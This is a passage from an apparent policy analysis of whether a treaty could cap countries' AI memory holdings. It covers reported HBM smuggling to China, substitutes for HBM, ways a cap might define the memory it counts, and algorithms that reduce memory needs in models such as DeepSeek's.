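Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that recovering HBM in this way was impossible, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis, which had published the original report, believed the shipments had stopped. In February 2026, the problem still appeared to be contained, according to AI Frontiers.

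In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that the smuggling technique was becoming more common. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises the route. One smuggler runs a chip design company whose processors are too weak for any data centre to buy. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix to these processors, and the packages travel to Hong Kong under the export code for a processor. Couriers and commuters carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops there heat the packages until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away.

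A chip broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of HBM3E that cost several hundred dollars a year earlier now costs about $4,000. At that price, the memory for an AI chip with four stacks would cost about $16,000. Huawei has added to the demand. It reportedly told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

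Many stacks crack or warp in the process. TechRadar, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, reports high failure rates when workshops heat the packages too much or too quickly, but nobody has published a figure. Stacks sell for enough that smugglers can lose many of them and still break even. If a smuggler spent $1,000 on each stack, including the decoy processor and the packaging, selling one in four would cover the cost.

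The two accounts, a year and a half apart, make it fairly likely that the method works, but they give little idea of how much HBM reaches China this way. The Information relied heavily on anonymous dealers, and TechRadar notes that its report contains no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Engineers who took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C found memory from both companies, but it could have come from stocks China bought before the controls.

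The decoy packages are also legally doubtful. TechRadar argues that processing can hardly be the dominant function of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. The bureau anticipated a simpler version of the trick, and its definition still covers HBM attached to a die that only controls the memory. But the bureau gave no test for which function is dominant, so an exporter can at least claim that processing is dominant even when the processor is very weak.

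The January 2026 limit on total DRAM bandwidth does not close this gap, because it only affects how officials treat chips that already need a licence, and a decoy is too slow to need one as a processor. Its definition of bandwidth would work if a treaty applied it to every package. A decoy with one stack of HBM3E would then count at about 1,000 GB/s, regardless of its processor. Exempting packages by their main function would probably recreate the problem.

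### Classifying shipments and adding up holdings

An export rule classifies an item when it crosses a border, so a decoy only has to look like a processor until it arrives. Under a cap on holdings, a state that imported 10,000 decoys with one 36 GB stack each would add 360,000 GB to its total, and removing the stacks would lower that total only if the workshops broke some of them. The state could still cheat by not declaring the stacks, so a cap would shift the incentive from disguising memory to hiding it.

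A cap would also have to include memory that no export rule covers, such as HBM that a country makes and uses at home. An inspector checking whether China was under a cap would need to know how much memory the country has, which export officials do not need to know to decide whether a shipment needs a licence.

A condition in the January 2026 policy is the closest the US rules come to limiting quantity. An applicant must show that its exports of a chip to China will be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers, measured in TPP. Because the comparison covers one product at a time, measuring it in gigabytes or gigabytes per second would give the same result. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China, with a combined bandwidth of 2.4 million TB/s. But the allowance grows with American sales and does not depend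 on how many other chips China already has.

A cap would also need rules on ownership. In May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that its licence rules apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate (Tolomia, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, 2026). *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes growing congressional interest in restricting remote access to advanced chips through cloud services.

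If a Chinese company owns a thousand B300s in Malaysia and rents them to customers in a third country, an export rule can apply to the owner, the location and the users at once without causing problems. But a treaty cap on each country's memory has to count the chips' 288,000 GB toward one country's total. A state could get around a cap based on location by keeping its chips abroad, and one based on ownership by renting from foreign companies.

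## Which kinds of memory a cap should count

Several companies already sell AI hardware without HBM, so the definition of memory in a cap also needs to cover the substitutes. The table compares these substitutes with an H100. The last column gives the number of devices needed to hold the 70 GB model from earlier examples.

| Memory | Product | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Devices to hold 70 GB |
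|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 1 |
| Probably LPDDR | Ascend 950PR | 128 | 1.6 | 1 |
| GDDR7 | RTX Pro 6000 workstation card | 96 | 1.6 | 1 |
| GDDR7 | RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 | 1.8 | 3 |
| SRAM | Groq's first chip | 0.23 | 80 | 305 |
| SRAM | Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 | 21,000 | 2 |
| DRAM bonded to the processor | CXMT samples | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| Server DRAM | Plug-in modules, read over a PCIe 5.0 link | Often thousands | 0.06 | Part of one server |
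| Flash | Solid-state drive | Often thousands | about 0.01 | Part of one drive |

The bandwidths of the 950PR and the RTX Pro 6000 come from Epoch AI. The RTX 5090's figures come from HotHardware's *NVIDIA Upgrades RTX Pro 5000 Blackwell GPU With Monstrous 72GB VRAM*, and the SRAM figures come from the manufacturers.

### Huawei's prefill chip

Epoch AI infers that the 950PR, the prefill version of Huawei's Ascend 950, does not use HBM, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the processor dies. The memory is probably LPDDR or a custom design with similar properties. The likely supplier is CXMT, China's largest DRAM manufacturer, which at the start of 2026 was making LPDDR in volume but very little HBM.

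Huawei gives a commercial reason for the choice. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of the company's leaders, said that prefill and recommendation systems need a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth, so cheaper memory lowers the customer's costs without hurting performance much. Scarcity and cost may both have influenced the decision.

The technical argument is sound. A 4,000-token prompt has 13 times as many tokens as the 950PR needs for arithmetic to become the limit. A mixture-of-experts model needs far more tokens at once, but an operator can reach that number by processing a few long prompts together.

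A cap on HBM alone would miss a large part of Huawei's production. Epoch AI cites a plan to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026 and estimates that Huawei will also make 430,000 Ascend 910Cs and 320,000 of the small 950DTs, both of which use HBM. By these numbers, the 950PR accounts for 53% of the memory capacity of Huawei's AI chips for the year, 31% of the memory bandwidth and 43% of the computing power. The estimates for the HBM chips are rough because they depend partly on how much memory Huawei stockpiled and smuggled.

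Slow memory can also replace HBM in decode if an operator buys more chips. According to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), a 950PR card cost more than 80,000 yuan in September 2026 and a 950DT more than 250,000. Five 950PRs have the same total bandwidth as two 950DTs (8 TB/s) and would cost about 400,000 yuan instead of 500,000. The comparison leaves out the extra power, space and networking for five cards. The shortage has also inflated the price of the 950DT, but a cap on HBM would probably raise it further.

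### Graphics memory

Each GDDR7 chip in the RTX 5090 gaming card delivers 112 GB/s, and the card's 16 chips together deliver 1,792 GB/s. Epoch AI considers the RTX Pro 6000, Nvidia's top workstation card with GDDR7, the closest match to the 950PR. The two have the same bandwidth and 4-bit arithmetic speed. Epoch AI would not be surprised if American AI companies used the Nvidia card for prefill.

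By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, mainly for inference, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan's *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026). Each card has 84 GB of GDDR7 and a bandwidth of 1.4 TB/s, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU with 84GB of GDDR7* (2026). Three million of them would hold 252 million GB, none of which would count under a cap on HBM. Together they would have more memory, and slightly more bandwidth, than all the AI chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

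Most of these cards will not arrive soon. Stan reports that Chinese orders had passed 6 million cards, while Nvidia could make at most 3 million worldwide in 2027 and had warned partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* reports that a month later the expected share had fallen to about 1% of orders worth $70 billion. At about $11,400 per card, that is roughly 60,000 cards, with 5 million GB of memory in total.

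The orders are still good evidence of how buyers would respond to a cap. In 2025, Chinese companies showed little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they hoped that Washington would let them buy stronger chips. They turned to workstation cards after that hope faded and computing power stayed scarce. A treaty that restricted HBM but not GDDR would probably push buyers toward GDDR cards too.

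Gaming cards are another source. Chinese technology companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation processors for AI, according to a Financial Times report described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a Chinese manufacturer that removes the processor and memory chips from RTX 5090s and mounts them on new boards that fit into servers. The evidence is a video on the Chinese site Bilibili, which shows that the method works but not how common it is.

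Rebuilding a card could also add memory. The RTX 5090 and RTX Pro 6000 use the same processor design, but the Pro 6000 has three times the memory because Nvidia uses larger memory chips and mounts them on both sides of the board. A workshop could in principle do the same to a 5090, if it could also get the card's firmware to accept the extra memory. A treaty that counted cards by their factory capacity would then miss two-thirds of the memory on the rebuilt card.

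### SRAM inside the processor

Groq and Cerebras, two American companies, designed AI processors that keep a model's weights in SRAM instead of separate memory chips. Groq's first chip has 230 MB of SRAM, so holding 70 GB of weights takes 305 chips. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, which gives it 44 GB, so two are enough. These counts exclude the memory needed for users' caches. Kimi K3, with 2,800 GB of weights at 8 bits, would need about 12,200 of the Groq chips or 64 of the Cerebras wafers.

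Using so much silicon makes the system faster. Even if the 305 Groq chips worked one at a time, reading 70 GB at 80 TB/s would take less than a millisecond, so the upper limit for one user would be about 1,140 tokens per second, compared with 48 on an H100. Real systems are slower because the chips have to pass results to each other, but SRAM is still attractive to companies that want very fast answers.

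Large companies have begun to pay for SRAM-based chips. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, in a deal that news reports valued at about $20 billion. Nvidia planned to ship the chips for decode in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's listing of an interview from the company's developer conference that year. Nvidia says the newer version has 500 MB of SRAM, which cuts the number of chips needed to hold 70 GB to 140. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras through 2028, reportedly for more than $10 billion. SRAM is therefore a commercial substitute for HBM in decode, where bandwidth matters most, although it remains too expensive per gigabyte to replace HBM everywhere.

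A treaty could count SRAM, but neither gigabytes nor gigabytes per second would give a sensible result. One Cerebras wafer has 55% of an H100's memory capacity and about 6,300 times its bandwidth, so it would barely count toward a capacity cap but would count as a large data centre under a bandwidth cap. The treaty would also need a minimum size, because nearly every other processor, including those in phones, contains some SRAM.

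Arithmetic speed is a better measure for these chips. Groq rates its first one at 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 6,000, or 0.38 of an H100. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would apply once a cluster had 43 such chips, while the 1,280 GB limit in MIRI's revised wording would not apply until it had more than 5,500.

### DRAM bonded to the processor

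HBM sits beside the processor, so its data must enter through the processor's edges. Huawei argues that this bottleneck worsens as chips grow. Doubling the width of a square processor quadruples its area and can quadruple its arithmetic throughput, but only doubles the length of its edges. Bonding DRAM directly above or below the processor lets data pass through the whole surface, so bandwidth can grow as fast as arithmetic throughput.

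The bonding method, called hybrid bonding, joins copper pads on the two dies without solder and allows far more connections than the solder bumps in most HBM. Epoch AI reports that US export rules do not cover most hybrid bonding equipment and that YMTC, a Chinese flash memory manufacturer, already uses the technique. Huawei's first Ascend chip with vertically stacked processor dies is not due until 2030. Nvidia also has longer-term plans to put memory on top of its processors.

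CXMT may have an alternative to HBM sooner. Sohail (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, summarises a report by the Korean outlet ZDNet that CXMT is moving towards customised 3D DRAM, partly because it cannot buy the equipment for advanced HBM. Chinese semiconductor companies have made several sample chips and are working on projects for customers. Nobody has shown that these chips can match HBM in AI inference, and the share of working units in mass production is unknown.

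A cap that defined HBM by the industry's published specifications would probably miss this memory. A density threshold should catch it, as long as the treaty did not exempt memory attached to a processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's threshold is 2 GB/s per square millimetre. DRAM covering a processor of 800 square millimetres would reach that threshold at 1.6 TB/s, which is the bandwidth of the 950PR.

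### Server memory and flash

Operators can also use a server's ordinary DRAM and flash drives for data that does not fit in an AI chip's own memory. Both are much too slow to hold all the data. A chip that read 70 GB of weights from server DRAM over a PCIe 5.0 connection would need more than a second for each token, and reading them from a fast flash drive would take about five seconds. But DRAM and flash can hold the cache of a user who is not currently waiting for an answer, or weights that the model rarely needs, if software moves the data back in time.

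Huawei is designing whole systems around this. Xu gave "a layered memory solution" as one reason why the 950PR does not need a huge local memory. The company's TaiShan 950 system has up to 32 general-purpose processors that share 48 TB of memory, as much as 375 950PR chips have in total. Huawei proposes connecting the TaiShan 950 to its AI systems to form one large memory pool, initially for recommendation systems.

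The speed at which an AI chip can read such a pool depends on how many chips share it. Each chip in the Ascend 950 series can receive about 1 TB/s through its network connections. If each of the TaiShan's 32 processors could supply 600 GB/s, a plausible rate for a large server processor, the pool could supply 19 AI chips at full speed. If all 8,192 chips of Huawei's largest 2026 system shared the pool equally, each would get 2.3 GB/s, which is slower than a flash drive. A treaty that counted memory above a certain speed would have to specify whether to use the 1 TB/s or the 2.3 GB/s figure.

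### Three scope rules

A treaty could define the memory it counts in roughly three ways:

- By name: only memory that qualifies as HBM.
- By performance: any memory above a threshold. Two versions are a density of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre for DRAM, and a total bandwidth of more than 1 TB/s per processor for all memory.
- By position: all memory that an AI processor can read faster than a set speed, here 100 GB/s, wherever it sits.

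The thresholds of 1 TB/s and 100 GB/s are only examples. The next table shows how the rules apply to the substitutes and to two consumer cases that treaty drafters would presumably want to leave alone.

| Case | By name | By density | By bandwidth | By position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Disputed | Probably missed | Caught | Caught |
| Workstation cards with GDDR7 | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
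| RTX 5090s rebuilt for servers | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| SRAM chips from Groq and Cerebras | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| DRAM bonded to the processor | Probably missed | Probably caught | Probably caught | Caught |
| Server DRAM and flash | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends on the connection |
| RTX 5090 in a gaming PC | Left alone | Left alone | Caught | Depends on the definition of an AI processor |
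| Phones and most laptops | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone | Depends on the definition of an AI processor |

Counting memory by name is simple but unreliable, as Huawei's 950PR chip shows. Huawei calls the chip's memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a "low-cost HBM", while Epoch AI thinks it is not HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, about a card built on the 950PR, repeats Huawei's description. If a treaty used the manufacturer's label, Huawei could remove the memory from the cap by renaming it.

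The name "HBM" could also cover consumer products. Gaming cards with HBM have existed since 2015, and Notebookcheck's *Huawei tipped to beat Apple to launch of world-first "HBM" DRAM smartphone* reports a rumour, which may prove false, that phone makers will adopt a form of it.

A density threshold separates HBM and similar designs well from other memory, so it misses GDDR. A GDDR7 chip that delivers 112 GB/s would have to cover less than 56 square millimetres to exceed the US threshold, and a typical package is about three times that size. Lowering the threshold to about 0.5 GB/s per square millimetre would catch GDDR7, but it would affect gaming cards as well as AI servers because both use the same chips.

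A threshold on total bandwidth covers nearly all the substitutes, but any limit low enough to include the 950PR also includes a top gaming card, the RTX 5090, which has 12% more bandwidth.

Counting by position is the most complete rule, and the US definition of total DRAM bandwidth already goes partway toward it. But the rule needs two further definitions, one of which is what counts as an AI processor. Arithmetic capacity doesn't neatly separate AI processors from other products. The RTX PRO 5500 has 21,760 processing cores according to TweakTown, the same number as the RTX 5090. Manufacturers also market many laptop processors as AI chips, and some of these read their memory faster than 100 GB/s.

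A fixed speed threshold would also cause trouble over time. A PCIe 5.0 connection carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, so server DRAM behind it would not count if the threshold were 100 GB/s. PCIe 6.0 doubles that speed, so an operator who upgraded the connection could have to declare several terabytes more without having bought any memory.

### Phones, PCs and the shared supply of DRAM

The widest rule would count all DRAM, most of which has nothing to do with AI. The 750,000 Huawei 950PR chips planned for 2026 need 96 million GB in total. Phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year, which at 8 GB each contain over 8 billion GB. Huawei could therefore equip all its 950PRs with a little over 1% of the DRAM that goes into phones. A cap on all DRAM would make phones and computers scarce before it restricted AI much.

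Consumers already face a mild version of this, because AI companies and electronics companies buy from the same factories. Hively (2026) reports in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* that tight DRAM supply has sharply raised the price of consumer graphics cards. According to *Micron discontinues 2GB GDDR7 chips for gaming GPUs* (Uko, 2026), Micron has stopped making the 2 GB GDDR7 chips common in gaming cards and is reportedly moving to 3 GB chips for AI processors. *Three major PC makers now using Chinese memory* (Warwick, 2026) reports that the shortage has led HP, Asus and Acer to put small amounts of CXMT memory into some notebooks for markets outside the United States. If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR, CXMT also supplies memory for Huawei's AI chips.

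The shared wafer supply also weakens a cap that covers only HBM. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, an HBM3 die is three or four times the size of an ordinary DDR5 or LPDDR5 die. If a treaty cut HBM production, manufacturers could use the same wafers to make several times as many ordinary dies. That would help phone and PC buyers, but it would also make the main substitutes for HBM cheaper just when AI companies had the most reason to buy them.

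### Combining capacity, bandwidth and place of use

Capacity and bandwidth together separate today's products better than either does alone. Suppose a treaty counted the memory attached to any processor that had at least 64 GB and at least 1 TB/s:

| Device | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 12–16 | less than 0.1 | No |
| PlayStation 5 | 16 | 0.45 | No |
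| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | up to 512 | 0.8 | No |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 1.8 | No |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 84 | 1.4 | Yes |
| RTX Pro 6000 | 96 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 | 1.6 | Yes |
| H20 | 96 | 4.0 | Yes |

A capacity limit alone would include Apple's Mac desktop, and a bandwidth limit alone would include the gaming card. The combined rule excludes both and covers the 950PR, whatever Huawei calls its memory. Its main burden would fall on engineers and film studios that use workstation cards for work other than AI.

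The rule would not stay accurate for long. Replacing the RTX 5090's 2 GB memory chips with 3 GB ones would give it 48 GB, and a later gaming card could easily pass 64 GB. Huawei could sell a version of the 950PR with 60 GB. An operator would need about twice as many of these to get the same capacity, but none of their memory would count towards the cap. A million RTX 5090s, with 32 million GB in total, would also remain outside the cap even if a company installed them all in data centres.

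Considering where memory is used can close most of these gaps. A treaty could apply the combined rule to individual products and also count all fast memory in any large cluster, whatever the processor. Reaching MIRI's monitoring threshold of 1,280 GB, for example, would take 40 RTX 5090s, far more than a gamer would own.

Capacity alone would again be a poor threshold, since three fully equipped Mac Studios have more than 1,280 GB between them. If a cluster also had to match the total bandwidth of 16 H100s, about 54 TB/s, it would take 66 Macs to reach the threshold. SRAM would need a separate limit based on arithmetic performance, because it takes so many Groq chips to reach 1,280 GB.

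So no rule based on the memory itself seems to catch all the substitutes without also covering some consumer electronics. A rule that considers where the memory is can do much better. With such a rule, the second premise of the case for a cap, that a treaty can define memory so that substitutes do not escape, holds in a weaker form. But inspectors would then have to find the clusters and identify what is in them, which is also most of the work of enforcing a limit on H100-equivalents.

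## Algorithms that need less memory for the same result

Inspectors can count gigabytes, but how much a developer can do with each gigabyte depends on software, which changes quickly and is easy to copy. Memory-saving methods work in different ways, so they weaken different caps.

| Method | What it reduces | Effect on a cap on GB | Effect on a cap on GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query and latent attention | Size of the cache | Weakens it | Weakens it |
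| Fewer bits per number | Size of the weights and cache | Weakens it | Weakens it |
| Sparse attention | Share of the cache read for each token | None, or slightly tightens it | Weakens it |
| Speculative decoding | How often the chip reads the weights | Slightly tightens it | Weakens it, mainly with few users |
| Moving data to server memory | Data held in fast memory | Weakens it if server memory does not count | Little |
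| Leaner optimisers | Memory needed for training | Weakens it for training | Little |

Shrinking the cache or the weights weakens both caps because smaller data also takes less time to read.

### Smaller caches

In attention, the model compares lists of numbers called queries with the keys in the cache to determine which cached values matter for the new token. Many units called heads do this in parallel. In the original design, each head had its own keys and values, and the cache stored all of them.

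Grouped-query attention lets several attention heads share one set of keys and values. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues tested it on Google's T5-XXL model in *GQA* (2023). The original model averaged 47.2 on summarising, translation and question answering, and took 1.51 seconds per text. With its heads split into eight groups, it averaged 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds. Sharing a single set among all heads was slightly faster still, but the score dropped to 46.6. The researchers converted the existing model rather than training a new one, using about 5% of its original training computation.

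Llama 3.1 405B has 128 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, which makes its cache 16 times smaller. Without sharing, the cache for a single user with 128,000 tokens would take up 1,057 GB.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek developed, shrinks the cache further. The model learns during training to compress the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers, and it caches only that list. Zhao and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's cache at 70.272 KB per token, compared with 327.68 KB for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which uses grouped-query attention as Llama does. For 128,000 tokens, the cache takes 9 GB for DeepSeek-V3, 42 GB for Qwen and 66 GB for Llama.

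Compression accounts for only part of the difference, because DeepSeek-V3 also has fewer layers than Llama (61 versus 126). In each layer, DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token and Llama stores 2,048, so DeepSeek-V3's cache is 3.6 times smaller per layer and 7.3 times smaller overall. This comparison doesn't measure quality, but DeepSeek-V3 was close to the state of the art, so latent attention is unlikely to have done much harm.

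### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation, which stores each number in fewer bits, saves memory in direct proportion but introduces rounding errors. Zhao and colleagues found that training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% in relative terms, in tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights.

Developers have since moved to 4 bits for much of the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that store most of their experts' weights in 4 bits. DeepSeek included the rounding in the last part of training so that the models could adapt to it. The 4-bit weights take half the space of 8-bit ones, but current chips do not calculate any faster with them, because the other number in each multiplication still has 8 bits. In this case, quantisation weakens a cap on memory but not a limit on arithmetic.

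The cache can shrink in the same way. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), a method developed mainly at Google, first applies a random rotation to each list of numbers. This spreads the information evenly, so no single number is unusually large and a fixed rounding table works well for all of them. One version uses an extra bit per number to correct a bias that the rounding causes when the model compares queries with keys.

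The researchers tested the method on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, using a version of Llama with 8 billion weights:

| Bits per number in the cache | Average score |
|---|---|
| 16 (no compression) | 50.06 |
| 3.5 | 50.06 |
| 2.5 | 49.44 |

Storing the cache at 3.5 bits makes it 4.6 times smaller with no loss in the average score. The model also found a sentence hidden in texts of up to 104,000 tokens as reliably as before. But these were small models, and larger ones on harder tasks might be more sensitive to the compression.

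Further gains of this kind are limited. Zandieh and colleagues proved that no rounding method can guarantee a squared error below 1/4^b with b bits per number, if the numbers can take any pattern. TurboQuant's error is at most 2.7 times this minimum. Since removing one bit multiplies the minimum error by four, a perfect method could match TurboQuant's error while saving at most about 0.7 bits per number. Going from 3.5 bits to 2.8 would save another 20% of the memory. This limit does not apply to methods that exploit regularities in real caches or change what the model stores.

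### Reading less for each token

Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads only the parts that seem relevant. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called an indexer scores every earlier token, and the model reads the cache entries of the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. In a context of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6% of the entries.

The saving in bandwidth is smaller than this suggests, because the indexer has to read a short key for every earlier token. If this key takes 128 bytes per layer, compared with 1,152 bytes for the full entry, the chip reads about 19 MB per layer instead of 147 MB, an eightfold saving. The extra keys also make the stored data 11% larger, so sparse attention would weaken a cap on memory bandwidth but slightly tighten a cap on memory capacity.

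DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality in the sparse model compared with the previous version, and users of a public comparison site rated the two about equally. The sparse model scored four points higher on one independent test with long texts. Converting the old model took further training on about 946 billion tokens, so only a well-equipped developer could do it.

Such savings can lower a model's scores when taken too far. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports tests in which several layers of DeepSeek-V3.2 shared one selection of tokens. Scores hardly changed when one layer in eight made its own selection, but when only one in 32 did, the score on LongBench v2, a harder set of long-text tasks, fell by about 30 points. Extra training to imitate the original model reduced the loss to about 5 points.

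Speculative decoding reads the weights fewer times for the same output. A small module guesses the next tokens, and the full model checks several guesses in one pass, which reads the weights only once. DeepSeek-V3's version, called multi-token prediction, guesses one extra token. Zhao and colleagues report that 80–90% of the guesses are right, so each pass should produce 1.8 to 1.9 tokens. The measured speedup was 1.8-fold, with no loss of accuracy.

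The method speeds up each answer, but wrong guesses waste some arithmetic and the system's total output falls slightly. Under a bandwidth cap, it would therefore help most for operators with few users per chip and plenty of spare arithmetic capacity.

### How DeepSeek reached 890 bytes

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows how far these methods go in combination. The model's long-term cache takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter of the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an earlier model from the same year. The number follows from the design:

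- A cache entry has 512 numbers at 4 bits each, plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, which makes 288 bytes.
- The indexer's key has 128 numbers and takes 68 bytes, so each entry needs 356 bytes in total.
- In the first half of the model, three layers each store one entry for every two tokens. In the second half, one layer stores an entry for every token. That makes 2.5 entries per token.
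- 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes.

The other layers reuse these entries. If each of the 38 layers that use the long-term cache stored its own entry for every token, the cache would be 15 times larger, so sharing entries between layers saves much more memory here than going from 8 bits to 4.

The effect on quality is hard to isolate because DeepSeek also improved the training data and changed the model's size. Before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 on LongBench v2. V4-Flash had scored 44.7 with about half as many weights, and V4-Pro had scored 51.5 with three times as many weights as V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek acknowledges that the model may select the wrong entries in untested situations.

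### Moving data to ordinary memory

Storing experts in ordinary server memory works poorly when there are many users, partly because the model selects experts only just before using them. DeepSeek's Engram avoids this problem with a lookup table. The last two or three tokens of the text determine which rows of the table the model needs, so the server can fetch them while the chip is still working on earlier layers (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*).

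In one test, a table with 100 billion weights was stored entirely in server memory. A model with 8 billion weights of its own produced 6,140 tokens per second with the table and 6,316 without it, so the table made it 2.8% slower.

The table also makes models better. With the same total number of weights and the same amount of arithmetic, a 27-billion-weight model with Engram beat an ordinary mixture of experts by 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 5 points on BBH, a test of reasoning. With the table switched off, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual questions but 81–93% on reading comprehension.

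The most important result for a memory cap is how many weights can move out of fast memory into the table. Cheng and colleagues varied the share of inactive weights in the table, using models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion weights, of which each token used about a tenth. Models performed best with a share of 20–25%, but those with 60% still performed about as well as models without a table. Moving 60% would take 54% of all the weights out of fast memory. Nobody seems to have shown that the same split works in a model a hundred times larger.

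DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already has 196 billion weights in such tables, a quarter of its total. Each token needs only about 12 KB from them, so a PCIe 5.0 link at 64 GB/s could in principle supply more than 5 million tokens per second. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) argues that the tables also suit memory pools outside the AI chips.

A cap that counted only HBM would miss these tables while they are in server memory but would cover them at some stages. DeepSeek spreads the tables over its AI chips during pretraining, and keeps them in the chips' memory during reinforcement learning because holding them in server memory risked crashes.

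Caches can also be moved to flash drives. DeepSeek stores the long-term cache of inactive conversations there for at least 72 hours and loads it again when the user returns.

### Training with less memory

Standard training keeps 16 bytes in memory per weight, and 8 of them hold the optimiser's two running averages at 32 bits each. An 8-bit optimiser stores each average in one byte, which cuts the total to 10 bytes. DeepSeek kept only one average for the Engram tables and reports better results than with Adam. For 196 billion weights, dropping one 32-bit average saves 784 GB.

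These savings matter most for secret training on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s. At 10 bytes per weight instead of 16, the cluster could hold the training state of a model with 128 billion weights instead of 80 billion, not counting memory for activations. Sharding, which divides the training state among chips, does not reduce the total memory needed.

### A 1,000 GB allowance before and after

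Suppose an operator may use 1,000 GB of fast memory to run DeepSeek-V3 for users with 128,000 tokens each. At 8 bits, the weights take 671 GB, which leaves 329 GB for caches. The example starts with a hypothetical version that has the same 61 layers but uses grouped-query attention and caches as much data per layer as Llama. It then adds latent attention, then the 4-bit cache format of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which takes 4.5 bits per number including scaling factors.

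| Version | Cache per token | Cache per user | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention, 16-bit cache | 250 KB | 32 GB | 10 |
| Latent attention, 16-bit cache | 70 KB | 9 GB | 36 |
| Latent attention, 4.5-bit cache | 20 KB | 2.5 GB | 130 |

Together, the two methods allow 13 times as many users. Their savings multiply because one reduces how many numbers the model stores and the other reduces the size of each number. Starting from Llama's 516 KB would have exaggerated the result, because that figure is higher partly due to Llama's extra layers. TurboQuant's 4.6-fold saving also cannot be applied to the 890 bytes of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because that figure already includes 4-bit storage.

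Storing the weights in 4 bits as well would free another 336 GB and raise the number of users to about 260.

### How quickly a cap loses its force

A treaty that fixed the allowance at 1,000 GB would have permitted all of these increases. Chatham House's opinion piece *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar argument about American export controls. It holds that developers such as DeepSeek adapted to scarce hardware, partly through better memory management, and that any single point of control will eventually fail. It gives no rates, and it concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

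Limits on arithmetic have the same weakness, because algorithms also come to need less arithmetic for the same result. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that amounts to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. A memory cap would be worse in this respect only if it eroded faster than that.

The cache per token in DeepSeek's models shrank 437-fold between the company's first large model, from late 2023, and V4.1-Flash in September 2026, or roughly ninefold per year. But a system also has to store the weights, which grew from 67 billion to 552 billion. For 100 users with 128,000 tokens each, the total memory needed at 8 bits per weight fell from about 5,050 GB to 563 GB, or only about 2.2-fold per year. With a single user, the newer model needs nearly five times as much memory as the old one.

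This calculation is artificial, since the first model could not handle such long contexts. It also understates the progress, because V4.1-Flash is far more capable than the first model, and a modern model that only matched the first could be much smaller.

Comparing models released closer together avoids some of these problems:

| Change | Memory | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2 to V4-Pro, with a million tokens | Cache down 90% | Operations per token down 73% |
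| V3.2 to V4-Flash, with a million tokens | Cache down 93% | Operations per token down 90% |
| V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash | Weights in fast memory down 65% | Training operations down about 55%, active weights when writing down 67% |

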